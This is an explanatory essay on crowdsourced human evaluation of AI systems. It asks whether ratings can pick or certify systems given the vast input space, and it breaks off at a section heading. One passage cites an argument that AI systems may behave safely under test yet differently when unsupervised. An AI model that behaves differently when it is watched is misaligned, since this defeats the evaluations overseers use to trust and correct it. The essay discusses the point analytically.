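# Crowdsourced human evaluation of AI systems and the size of the input space

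## The proposal, the objection and the terms they use

In crowdsourced human evaluation of AI systems, large numbers of people judge what the systems produce, and their judgments are used to compare, choose or improve the systems. The people may work for pay, volunteer on a public website, or press a button in a product they already use. The practice could be extended so that everyone on the internet rated the outputs of AI systems and the world adopted whichever system came out best. A common objection is that this could not work however many people took part, because the things one might ask an AI system vastly outnumber the ratings that humanity could ever give.

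Whether the objection succeeds depends on what one wants the ratings to show, and stating that properly takes some vocabulary.

### Models, inputs and outputs

Most current AI systems are built around a language model, a program that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. A token is a piece of text, such as a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. To write an answer, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

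Developers first train such a model to predict a very large body of text. A model with only this training may produce repetitive or harmful text, as *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024) points out, so developers usually add training on human feedback. People judge example outputs, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind that people judged better. They often do this using a reward model, a second model that learns from human ratings to predict the rating of a new output.

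An input is everything a system receives before it answers: the prompt, the earlier conversation, any files, and the results of tools such as a web search. The question "Can I take this with alcohol?" is a different input when it follows a photograph of a pill packet than when it arrives alone. Changing one digit in an attached spreadsheet also produces a different input. The input space is the set of all inputs a system could receive. The output is what the system returns, which may be prose, a picture, a computer program or a series of actions such as sending emails.

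The program draws its tokens partly by chance, so the same input can lead to different outputs. A person who rates an answer is therefore judging only one of the answers the system could have given to that input. Many safety evaluations look at a single output per input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises this practice and adds that even several hundred outputs per input are probably too few to show how prone a model is to misbehave.

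### How people rate outputs

A rater is a person who judges an output, whether as a paid worker, a volunteer or a user of a product. Some tasks need no raters. If a program sorts bank transactions into fraudulent and honest ones, experts can label a batch in advance and anyone can check the program's answers against the labels. This method fails for open-ended requests because, as Huyen explains in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, they have too many correct responses for anyone to list. A letter of condolence, for example, has no answer key, so somebody has to read it to judge it.

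The rater can then give it a score, say from one to five. Scores allow fine distinctions, but one rater may give a four where another would give a three. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers are a cruder scale with two levels.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one or declares a tie. A large practical advantage is that raters no longer need to share a scale. However, the result is only relative, so an output can be the better of the two and still be bad. Companies also infer judgments from the ordinary use of their products, for instance when a user rephrases a question the system has just answered.

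### A weak proposal and a strong one

Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) ask in *Beyond Leaderboards* whether letting millions of users vote might be the best test of an AI model. Their question leaves open what the vote would test, and there are two quite different answers.

The weak form of the proposal is to use ratings to pick the better of the available systems, meaning the one whose outputs people would on the whole prefer, given what they actually ask. The largest existing example is Arena, a public voting platform formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Two anonymous models answer the same prompt side by side, the user votes, and the platform combines the votes into a public ranking. LMArena describes the ranking's purpose modestly, as showing which models people prefer.

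In the strong form of the proposal, ratings show that the chosen system is safe to rely on. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, comes close to this view in *Investing in LMArena* (2025). He hopes that "Arena-tested" will become a seal of quality for AI, and pictures a world in which continuous evaluation by millions of users proves a system's reliability, so that nobody has to take the vendor's word for it. He looks forward to models that hospitals can trust for diagnoses and courts can trust for analysis. However, the post announces his firm's investment in LMArena, and it describes a hope for the future. It lists "safety-critical assessments" among the things that Arena still planned to build, so even Midha may not think that the current kind of voting is enough.

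The two forms of the proposal are easy to confuse. When LMArena announced its funding in May 2025, it described its platform as a place for evaluating and improving "AI reliability", although its users choose the answer they like better. In *$100M in eight months*, a letter to users, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, makes a third kind of claim, that people guide AI "towards your values" by voting and that participation matters much as it does in a democracy. This claim is about who ought to have a say in how AI develops. It may well be right, but it settles neither form of the proposal, because people who are entitled to choose can still choose badly.

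People were choosing among computer-generated designs before language models existed. In evolutionary computation, a program generates many candidate designs, scores them with a formula, and breeds new candidates from the best. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) defines interactive evolution as the same process with a human user in place of the formula. It traces the method to Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like drawings by picking the ones he liked, and reports that fatigue usually stops a user after 10 or 20 generations. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website that got round this fatigue by letting users continue from one another's images. The site collected over 7,000 published pictures from more than 140,000 generations.

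The parallel is limited because a person who selects a picture has seen all of it, whereas a person who prefers one chatbot's answer has seen almost nothing of what that chatbot can do. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a closer parallel, a plan for learning human values by asking people many questions about what is better or worse, training a model on their answers, and optimising the AI system to do well according to that model. The trained model is meant to cover decisions that nobody was asked about.

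### The objection in three premises

An earlier version of the objection comes from software engineering. Around 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *On the reliability of programs*, considered how to check that a university's computer multiplied correctly. The machine multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications, and it performed about 2^14 of them per second. Trying them all would take 2^40 seconds, or some 30,000 years. Dijkstra thought checking only a sample was hopelessly inadequate, because it could miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but can never show that it has none.

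Dijkstra drew this moral for anyone who treats a mechanism as a black box, looking only at what goes in and what comes out. Raters are in exactly that position. Applied to them, the argument needs three premises:

1. Possible inputs outnumber the judgments people could make.
2. Ratings on some inputs do not show how a system behaves on others.
3. Choosing well requires knowing a system's behaviour on nearly all inputs.

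These premises imply that people could not give enough ratings to choose well. People who raise the objection tend to emphasize the enormous numbers in premise 1, but those numbers alone do not establish the conclusion. If ratings on some inputs were informative about the rest, rating a sample could be enough. And if a good choice did not require near-complete knowledge, much of what people still did not know might not matter.

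Statements close to premise 1 are easy to find. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that even the makers of large community-sourced test sets doubt that an exhaustive one is possible, though their concern is the number of possible outputs. In *Counting arguments and AI*, a post on a personal blog, segyges discusses a bolder argument that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible "situations", and that no machine learning system could therefore approximate a conversation better than chance. Language models now hold such conversations all the time, so the inference from the count alone must be wrong. The blogger's explanation is that behaviours resemble one another and that nearly all of the 10^270 possibilities are nonsense. The blogger does not dispute the count, but denies that the cases are unrelated, which is the point at issue in premise 2.

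Premise 2 has two separate grounds. The first, from Dijkstra, is that the cases tried may have nothing to do with an untried one. The second is that a system may behave differently because it is being tested. *Nobody knows how to reliably test for AI safety* argues that safe behaviour under test conditions is no reason at all to expect safe behaviour in the wider world, and compares the system to a child who never drinks at home under a parent's eye but may well drink at college. The worry in that comparison comes from the change in supervision, and it would be just as great if home and college were the only two situations in the world. The comparison therefore doesn't support an argument from the size of the input space.

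The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises a milder version of the worry in its discussion of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Certain problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real-world use, which makes tests before release inadequate. This partly favours crowdsourced ratings, at least when they come from people using a system for their own purposes, because those ratings reflect real-world use, although they come only after the system is released.

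### What the proposal itself assumes

The proposal rests on the premise that a rating shows whether an output is good. The size of the input space does not affect whether this premise is true. If raters cannot tell a sound answer from an unsound one, rating the outputs for every possible input would still not show which outputs are good.

Irving and Askell favour learning from human judgment but describe several ways it can go wrong. People answer quickly and with biases. They may also lack the knowledge a question requires. For example, judging whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice may require knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions, such as which transit system would be best for a city, take more thought than a person can give them in the time available. Sometimes the right answer depends on a community's customs, which an outsider might not know. Irving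 and Askell also expect the problem to grow, since more capable systems may give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

Huyen makes a similar point with homework. Most people can spot an error in a first-grader's arithmetic, but few can spot one in doctoral-level mathematics. Even where no special expertise is needed, checking can take more work than a casual rater will do. A gibberish summary of a book is obvious at once, but you might have to read the book to judge a fluent one.

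### Average-case and worst-case claims

Premise 3 depends on what "choosing well" means. Someone deciding between two restaurants can sensibly rely on earlier diners' opinions. Those diners have tried only a few of the possible combinations of dish, cook and evening, but the choice only requires knowing which place will probably serve the better dinner, and a bad dinner spoils only an evening. An engineer certifying a bridge cannot rely on most crossings so far having gone well, because the engineer has to vouch for every load up to a stated limit, including loads that no vehicle has yet put on the bridge.

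Choosing the restaurant calls for an average-case claim: a claim about how well a system does over the distribution of use, meaning how often each kind of input occurs when people use the system. Write p(x) for the share of all use that input x makes up, and q(x) for the average quality of a system's outputs on that input. The system's average-case quality is then

Q = Σ p(x) · q(x),

where the sum runs over the whole input space. An input that nobody ever sends has p(x) = 0 and contributes nothing. To choose between systems A and B on these terms, one needs to know only which of them has the larger Q.

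A certificate for a bridge is a worst-case claim. The equivalent claim for an AI system is that it does not fail badly on any input, or on any input from a stated set. This claim does not depend on the shares p(x), so an input that turns up once in a decade counts as much as one that turns up every minute.

A claim about average quality and a claim that a system never produces a dangerous output can favor different systems. Suppose system A scores 8 out of 10 for quality on every input. System B scores 9 on every input except for a few that make up one millionth of all use, where its output is dangerous and scores 0. B is better on average, with a mean of 8.999991, but only A never produces a dangerous output.

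The weak form of the proposal needs only a comparative claim about the average case. The strong form is harder to classify, because the claim it needs depends on what people would be relying on the system for. Dijkstra faced a version of this question with the multiplier. He argued that programmers depend on the machine to get any product right, because they write in terms of variables and do not know in advance which numbers will turn up. He therefore rejected what he called the simple-minded view, that only the tiny set of multiplications the machine would ever perform mattered.

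A hospital that relied on an AI system for diagnoses would not know in advance which patients would turn up either. It already accepts some rate of mistaken diagnoses from its doctors and might accept a similar rate from the system. But it could hardly accept a system that gives lethal advice for some unknown class of patients. Anyone who defends the strong form therefore has to say which inputs the promise covers and what counts as failing badly on them.

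## How many inputs there are and how many people could rate

Premise 1 is that possible inputs outnumber the judgments people could make, which a few multiplications can check.

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is typical, and it allows 100,000^5, or 10^25, different inputs of exactly five tokens, about the length of "Why is the sky blue".

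If all eight billion people alive rated one output every second, without sleeping, for a century (about 3.16 × 10^9 seconds), they would produce about 2.5 × 10^19 ratings. That is one rating for every 400,000 inputs of five tokens. Rating every five-token input once would take them 40 million years.

Input length matters far more than rating speed. The same population, rating without rest, would cover every three-token input in about 35 hours and every four-token input in about 400 years. If each person instead rated ten outputs a day, they would produce about 3 × 10^15 ratings in a century, enough for the three-token inputs but not for the four-token ones.

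*Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, by Ashoff and Rodu, counts words rather than tokens. It uses a dictionary with about 470,000 entries and puts the number of three-word combinations "on the order of" 10^16. This is slightly too low. The cube of 470,000 is about 10^17, and one gets 10^16 only by ignoring word order, which would make "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same input. The imaginary raters could rate all 10^17 combinations in about five months. But most texts are longer than three words, as the paper points out, and four-word strings would take the raters nearly 200,000 years.

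They also remark that even many users will miss vulnerabilities in a model, and that less popular models fare worse because fewer people try them. This is plausible, but they do not measure it, and the number of possible inputs is not enough to establish it. Untried inputs expose new vulnerabilities only if the system does something on them that it does not do on the inputs people have tried.

### Most strings are nonsense

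Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. Five tokens drawn at random might read "harbour ;; Tuesday un the", and nobody needs to know how a system answers that. The relevant count is therefore the number of plausible inputs, and there is an old way to estimate it.

Claude Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measured how well a person can guess the next letter of a text. The person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with the space counted as a 27th letter, and was told the correct letter after each wrong guess. In one passage of 129 letters, the first guess was right 89 times. In a later test, where the person could see about 100 letters of preceding text, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

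Shannon used results like these to estimate the entropy of English, the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to determine the next letter. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, this would be about 4.8 bits. His estimate for ordinary literary English was roughly one bit per letter. This makes the next letter about as uncertain, on average, as a coin toss, so there are about 2^100, or about 10^30, plausible messages of 100 letters.

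The reply is right that most strings are nonsense. There are about 10^143 strings of 100 letters and spaces, and Shannon's estimate implies that only one in 10^113 of them makes sense. But the remaining 10^30 are 50 billion times the number of ratings that a century of non-stop work would produce.

One bit per letter is a rough figure. Shannon's experiment put the entropy of a letter that follows about 100 others between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. At 0.6 bits for every letter, there would be only 2^60 messages of 100 letters, about 10^18, which humanity could rate in under five years. But 0.6 bits is too low for the opening letters, which have little before them and are much harder to guess. Using Shannon's lower bound for each of the first 15 letters and 0.6 bits for each of the other 85 gives about 74 bits, or roughly 2 × 10^22 messages, which would take about 80,000 years to rate.

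His main samples came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and he found that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to predict. Requests to a chatbot might be easier or harder still. This uncertainty makes little difference, because doubling the length of a message roughly squares the number of messages. At 200 letters, even 0.6 bits per letter gives 10^36 messages.

Ashoff and Rodu note that a language model accepts ungrammatical text, and that nonsense can also trigger bad behaviour. A worst-case claim may therefore have to cover nonsensical inputs too.

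### Longer inputs and repeated answers

A hundred letters is a short message for a chatbot, since people now paste in whole contracts. At one bit of entropy per letter, there are about 10^903 plausible versions of a single 3,000-letter page. Shannon suspected that English is even more predictable when structure across paragraphs and chapters is taken into account. If that halved the entropy, there would still be about 10^451 versions of the page.

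Conversation enlarges the input space even when every message is ordinary, because the earlier conversation is part of the input. If a user had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there would be 1,000^7 = 10^21 possible conversations after seven turns, each a separate input. That is about 40 times the century's ratings, and it ignores the different replies the system might have given along the way.

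Images add far more possible inputs. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with the usual 24 bits of colour per pixel, can take about 10^72,000 forms. Most of them look like static, but photographs of one pill packet from different angles and in different light are also different inputs. Tool results are also hard to list because many of them don't exist yet. A system that searches the web for today's news will receive a different input tomorrow, so even a complete list of inputs would soon be out of date.

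One rating per input would not be enough, because the same input can produce different answers. How much they vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, and at higher values it more often picks a less likely one. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when two small models were repeatedly sent identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

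Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it. In the same experiment, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini still produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs. *GYROval* (2026) reports a larger test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. This variation came from how servers process requests in batches, and it disappeared when the lab used software whose results do not depend on the batch. A developer could therefore eliminate it, but few chatbot users could.

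An AI system's answers to the same input can differ in quality as well as wording. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 attempts by AI agents at tasks scored as solved or unsolved. Repeating an identical set-up changed the share of tasks solved, and a gain of three percentage points on a single run could be chance. If an input needs 100 ratings before the average quality of its answers becomes clear, the century's 2.5 × 10^19 ratings cover only 2.5 × 10^17 inputs.

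Premise 1 is therefore true, by a margin that no plausible change in the number or speed of the raters could close.

### Inputs that are equivalent for testing

Software testers have long faced numbers like these, and they do not try every input. For example, a program that sells cinema tickets might charge half price for children under 12. If it charges a nine-year-old correctly, it almost certainly charges an eight-year-old correctly too. A careful tester would try only a few ages, including 11 and 12, where a mistake is most likely.

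Testers call such a group of inputs an equivalence class. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, state the underlying assumption that if the system works correctly, or incorrectly, for one value in the class, it does the same for the others. They think this is often reasonable if the tester has drawn the classes well. Where it holds, the number of classes matters rather than the number of inputs, and there may be few classes.

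When a program has many settings, dividing the inputs into classes still leaves too many combinations to test. Twenty settings with ten values each have 10^20 combinations. Kuhn and colleagues therefore asked how many conditions must coincide to cause a fault. A microwave oven that fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes has a fault involving two conditions. Any test with both values will reveal it, whatever the other settings are.

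Kuhn and his colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. One of those studies covered 342 recalls of medical devices for software faults. Testing every pair of values would have exposed the fault in 97% of the 109 recalls that had enough detail to analyse. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the documented failures. No failure in any of the software needed more than six conditions. Kuhn's employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since extended the work to thousands of failure reports. Its *Our Research Program* gives the same limit of six variables for "all, or nearly all" failures.

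If faults involve few conditions, a small set of tests can go a long way, because each test tries many pairs at once. Take 20 settings that can each be on or off. They have 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, yet eight tests are enough to try every pair of values. The method is simple enough to describe in full:

1. In the first test, switch everything off.
2. For the other seven tests, give each setting its own pattern, so that it is on in exactly four of the seven. There are 35 such patterns, which is more than enough for 20 settings.

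Any two settings are both off in the first test. Each is on in four of the other seven tests, so both must be on together in at least one. Since their patterns differ, each is also on in some test where the other is off, which completes the four possible combinations. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the general theorem, which also implies that seven tests in total would be too few, since they can handle at most 15 settings. The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings.

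For the 20 settings with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of four values. A few hundred volunteers could rate that many outputs in an afternoon. So the size of an input space alone is a poor guide to how much testing a system needs.

### Why free text is harder

The method depends on knowing what the settings are. Kuhn and colleagues add that each setting should have few distinct values and that the software's behaviour should not depend on complicated sequences of events. They also concede that nobody can know in advance how many conditions a fault will involve. A conversation with a chatbot is a sequence of events, and a person might type anything at each step.

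One can still apply the method to a language model by varying something that has a fixed list of values. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*. Four answer options can appear in 24 orders, but six well-chosen orders are enough to place any three of the options in every possible sequence. With those six, they found many questions on which GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, changed its answer when only the order of the options changed.

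Free text has no such list. Suppose a user asks whether a medicine is safe with alcohol. The answer might depend on the drug, the dose and the user's age. It might also depend on the language of the question, a spelling mistake, an earlier remark about a party, or whether the user sounds worried. Another tester would list different factors, and neither tester could show that their list was complete.

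Testers of ordinary software can often justify their classes by looking at the program. Dijkstra warned that testing a black box never shows the absence of bugs, and in *Notes on Structured Programming* he recommended taking the mechanism's internal structure into account. A programmer who reads the code for the cinema tickets can see that it makes one comparison, between the age and 12, and so has reason to expect the same result for ages eight and nine. Raters cannot inspect an AI system this way, so they have to guess which inputs belong together.

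If models gave the same answer to all inputs with the same meaning, people would need to rate only one wording of each question, and the input space would be far smaller. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models. They took questions from two sets of factual problems and two of mathematical ones, had a language model reword each question several times, and discarded rewordings that failed automatic checks of meaning. People who compared a sample of about 1,250 pairs judged that 92 to 98% of them asked exactly the same thing. The researchers ran the models without deliberate randomness.

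Rewording the questions usually changed overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less consistent. On one of the factual sets, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the questions right in their original wording, and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across all the wordings. Yet its result depended on the wording for 30% of the questions, for instance right for one version and wrong for another. Gains on some questions had cancelled losses on others. The least consistent models, all small, gave conflicting results on up to 47% of questions. Larger models and those that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but all were affected.

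*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) included some of the newest models. It asked each model to describe a creature from another planet and scored each description from 0 to 10 by how many of its features departed from those of animals on Earth. With the original prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 and GPT-6 Astra 3.07. When the prompt was reworded to say "a living being that evolved on a planet other than Earth", GPT-6 Astra scored higher, 5.07 to 4.50. Each model gave only ten answers to each new wording, so a reversal that small could be due to chance. But across five rewordings GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.13 to 5.07, a wide spread for prompts that ask for much the same thing.

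Some behaviours are less sensitive to rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, repeated its main test with 262 reworded prompts and found no statistically reliable shift in any of four models. This fits with the results of Faghih and colleagues because both findings are about averages.

Trying a few phrasings on a few questions may not reveal which phrasings cause trouble, because a phrasing's effect can depend on the question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that, in a study of four models, a single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. In the testers' terms, this is a fault with two conditions. Eight tests can find such a fault among 20 switches, but that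 method needs a fixed set of switches, and the possible phrasings and questions have no limit.

Treating equivalent inputs as one therefore shrinks the input space by an unknown amount, but still leaves too many inputs for people to rate them all. GPT-4.1's results suggest that whether ratings of only some inputs are enough depends on what they are used for. The model's overall accuracy was nearly the same on the original questions and the rewordings, so a sample of either might have been enough to estimate it. But the model could answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when it was slightly reworded, so rating one wording would not have been enough for someone who needed the right answer to that particular question.

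## Why a sample of inputs can be enough to pick the better system

A poll of 1,000 people usually estimates each candidate's share of the vote to within about three percentage points, even though everyone else's vote remains unknown. Someone who wants the AI system with the higher average quality can estimate each system's average from a sample of inputs in much the same way. Premise 3 is therefore false for average-case claims, because people don't need to know a system's behaviour on nearly all inputs to choose well. They do need a good sample, though, which is harder to get than a large one.

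### Why the number of inputs drops out

Suppose each rating is either approval or disapproval. An evaluator draws an input at random, with each input x having probability p(x), its share of all use. The system answers the input once, and a randomly chosen person rates the answer. The probability of approval is Q, the system's average approval over the distribution of use. Repeating this n times is like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability Q. The share of approvals gets closer to Q as n grows, at the same rate whether there are a thousand possible inputs or 10^30.

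This procedure also works for systems that answer the same input in different ways. One rating per sampled input is enough to estimate the average, because the variation between answers is another source of randomness in each rating.

A poll is slightly more precise when the population is small, because pollsters never ask the same person twice. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of 3.08 points in a town of 100,000, and 3.10 points in a country of 100 million or an infinite population.

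In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound that covers every case. If n independent ratings all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their mean misses Q by e or more is at most 2·exp(−2ne²). To keep that probability below a, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/a) / (2e²).

For an estimate within one percentage point with 95% confidence, e = 0.01 and a = 0.05. Dividing ln(40), about 3.69, by 0.0002 gives about 18,400 ratings. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula. The bound is conservative because it requires no assumption about how the ratings vary, and pollsters' usual approximation gives about 9,600. Getting within a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many ratings, or about 1.84 million by Hoeffding's bound.

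With 100 systems, any of 100 estimates could be wrong. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them gives a = 0.0005 for each system and raises the requirement to about 41,500 ratings each. All 100 estimates then fall within one point of the truth with 95% confidence. If they do, the top-scoring system is at most two points worse than the best, since its score may be up to a point too high and the best system's up to a point too low. Even 10,000 systems would need only about 64,500 ratings each.

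For 100 systems, that makes about 4.1 million ratings. Arena's users cast about 1.8 million votes in the platform's first 16 months, according to the log that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyse in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. A single website could therefore collect enough ratings.

### Close contests

Two good systems may differ by less than the error in either one's score. It is then better to compare them directly and ask how many votes it takes to see which one wins more often. This depends on the preference margin d, the distance between a system's share of wins and one half. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the formula

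n ≈ 2.63/d².

If people prefer one system 56% of the time, which is 6 percentage points above an even split, about 731 votes give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes a test that wrongly finds a difference between equal systems 5% of the time. With 500 votes, the chance of detecting the difference is only about three in four, so an inconclusive result is poor evidence that the two systems are equally good.

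Lee leaves out ties, so these 731 votes all have a winner. Ties made up about a fifth of the votes in Arena's closer contests, so at that rate, getting 731 votes with a winner would take more than 900 votes in total.

Most of the contests Lee examined were much easier to decide than this. Among 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 0.32, which 26 votes are enough to detect. Six of the pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. Detecting a margin of 0.10 takes 263 votes, and detecting the six pairs' median margin of 0.072 takes about 500.

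Close contests also occur outside chat. In a collection of votes on computer-generated images, 14.2% of contests had margins of 0.10 or less. On a platform where people could run the programs that models wrote before voting, the figure was 41%. The typical close contest in these two collections had a margin of just under 0.05, which takes well over 1,000 votes to settle. The percentages are rough because Lee included contests with as few as ten votes. Two equally good systems would appear to differ by more than 0.10 in about a third of ten-vote contests.

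Suppose a platform tries to reduce the number of votes it needs by sorting its prompts into types, such as cooking, tax and poetry, and choosing how many votes each type gets. Lee proves that when the difference between two systems is spread thinly across many types, no division of the votes does substantially better than one proportional to how often each type occurs. Any other division gives some type less than its share of votes, and that could be the type on which the systems differ.

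If the difference between two systems lies mainly in a few types of input, a platform can detect it more easily by trying every type briefly and collecting the remaining votes on the promising ones. Lee tested this method by resampling existing votes. It did not help with Arena's data, but it helped slightly with MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, where the average chance of detecting a difference rose from 6.7% to 8.1%. Votes gathered this way do not reflect ordinary use, so a platform would have to reweight them to learn which system is better on average.

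Choosing which systems to compare makes each vote more useful. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the platform directs more votes to pairs of similar strength, because few votes are needed when one system is much stronger than the other.

Some comparisons will still be too close to settle. If people prefer B to A 50.1% of the time, detecting that preference takes 2.6 million votes. But anyone who picks A by mistake loses almost nothing if they care only about average quality.

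### What the calculations assume

The sampling argument has four conditions:

- The inputs are a random draw from the distribution of use.
- The judgments are independent of one another.
- The system stays the same while people rate it.
- An average is what one wants to know.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) states the usual assumption that every prompt comes from a fixed distribution, independently of earlier prompts. On a public website, the distribution can change over time, and prompts can depend on earlier ones.

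Judgments are not independent if the same people vote many times, because their tastes then count repeatedly. If every rater casts 20 votes, and any two votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the number of votes needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The increase was probably smaller for Arena in its first year, when it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average.

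An influence that all raters share, such as a passing fashion for chatty answers, is worse because recruiting more raters does not dilute it. If every two votes have a correlation of r, then n votes carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which is never more than 1/r. At a correlation of 0.001, even millions of votes carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. Detecting a margin of 0.05 at the usual standard takes about 1,050 independent votes, so no number of these correlated votes would be enough. Lee found almost no correlation in Arena's votes, but the check covered votes on the same prompt, which were very rare in that data, and did not cover votes by the same person.

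The system itself can change because companies update models without changing the product's name. Chen and his colleagues avoided this problem by studying 1.26 million votes on fixed versions of models. They found that the voters had changed. Arena lets voters mark both answers as bad, and the share who did so for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

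That is a shift of nearly eight points, compared with the one-point error expected from 18,400 ratings. A system rated in 2023 could look better than an equally good one rated in 2024. However, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so side-by-side comparisons stayed consistent. Chen and colleagues attribute the shift to rising standards, partly because the same voters became harsher over time. They had no access to the text of the prompts, so they could not rule out that people were also asking harder questions in ways the labels missed. Either explanation is a good reason to rate competing systems during the same period.

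As for wanting an average, a high one can hide rare disasters, and it can also hide disagreement between groups of users.

### Who votes and what they ask

Arena's inputs are whatever its visitors type, not a random sample of how people worldwide use AI. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the early conversations were in English.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 contained only a greeting such as "hi there", and users still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Users also asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry", a well-known test question for chatbots.

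The effect of such prompts on the ranking must be small, although Jung and colleagues warn that they add noise and can distort it. Greetings made up less than 1% of the votes. With 53 models in the data, the strawberry question accounts for about eight of the roughly 5,000 votes per model. People also greet chatbots in ordinary use, so a representative sample would contain some greetings. Easy prompts in general distort the ranking only if they are more common on the voting site than elsewhere. The large share of programming prompts is more worrying because it could easily change which system wins.

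Collecting more votes does not correct a skewed sample. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of the share of adults in India who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by various dates in 2021. One had a median of 25,000 responses, and the other had a median of 2,700 but a more careful design. Both gave estimates above the official figure, but the larger survey was off by 37 percentage points on average and the smaller by 14.

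*Missing data as data* defines the effective sample size of skewed data as the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers and users like 70% of them. They rate 12 of every 10,000 answers they like and 8 of every 10,000 they dislike. The company then collects 840,000 approvals and 240,000 disapprovals, an approval rate of 77.8%. A simple random sample of just 35 answers would typically come as close to the true 70%.

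A skewed sample of inputs distorts side-by-side comparisons less if the skew helps both systems equally, but when the systems are good at different things, the skew can favor one of them.

### When the mix of questions changes the winner

Suppose people prefer system A to system B on 60% of coding questions, but on only 45% of medical questions. A's overall share of wins then depends on how common each kind of question is:

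| Coding questions | Medical questions | A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 45% = 54% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 45% = 46.5% |

System A wins on a voting site with the first mix of questions, and system B wins in a medical service with the second. The lead switches when a third of the questions are about coding. About 1,600 votes would be enough to establish A's lead on the voting site. More votes there would make that result more certain but no more useful to the medical service.

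Real rankings change in the same way. The data-labelling company Scale AI runs a voting platform called SEAL Showdown. Its *SEAL Showdown* post on OpenAI's GPT-5 gives separate rankings for prompts with and without code. The model DeepSeek-R1-0528 ranked 6th on coding prompts and 17th on the others. It also ranked 17th overall, because few of the prompts involved coding.

In Arena's data, Jung and colleagues found that a model called minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 contests and lost 30, a margin of 0.32 that is far too large to be luck. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. In other categories, such as home maintenance, the ranking was almost the same as the overall one.

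Language may matter as well. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings to groups of Arena votes in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. Grok 4 was in the top five overall but came 52nd and last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of the variation between groups is probably chance, since the researchers included groups with as few as 50 votes and tested each ranking on the votes used to fit it. But chance is not the whole explanation, because dividing the votes by language separated the models much more sharply than dividing them at random. Moondra and colleagues recommend choosing a small set of models that together suit most users, which the proposal to adopt a single winner rules out.

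### Reweighting and recruited panels

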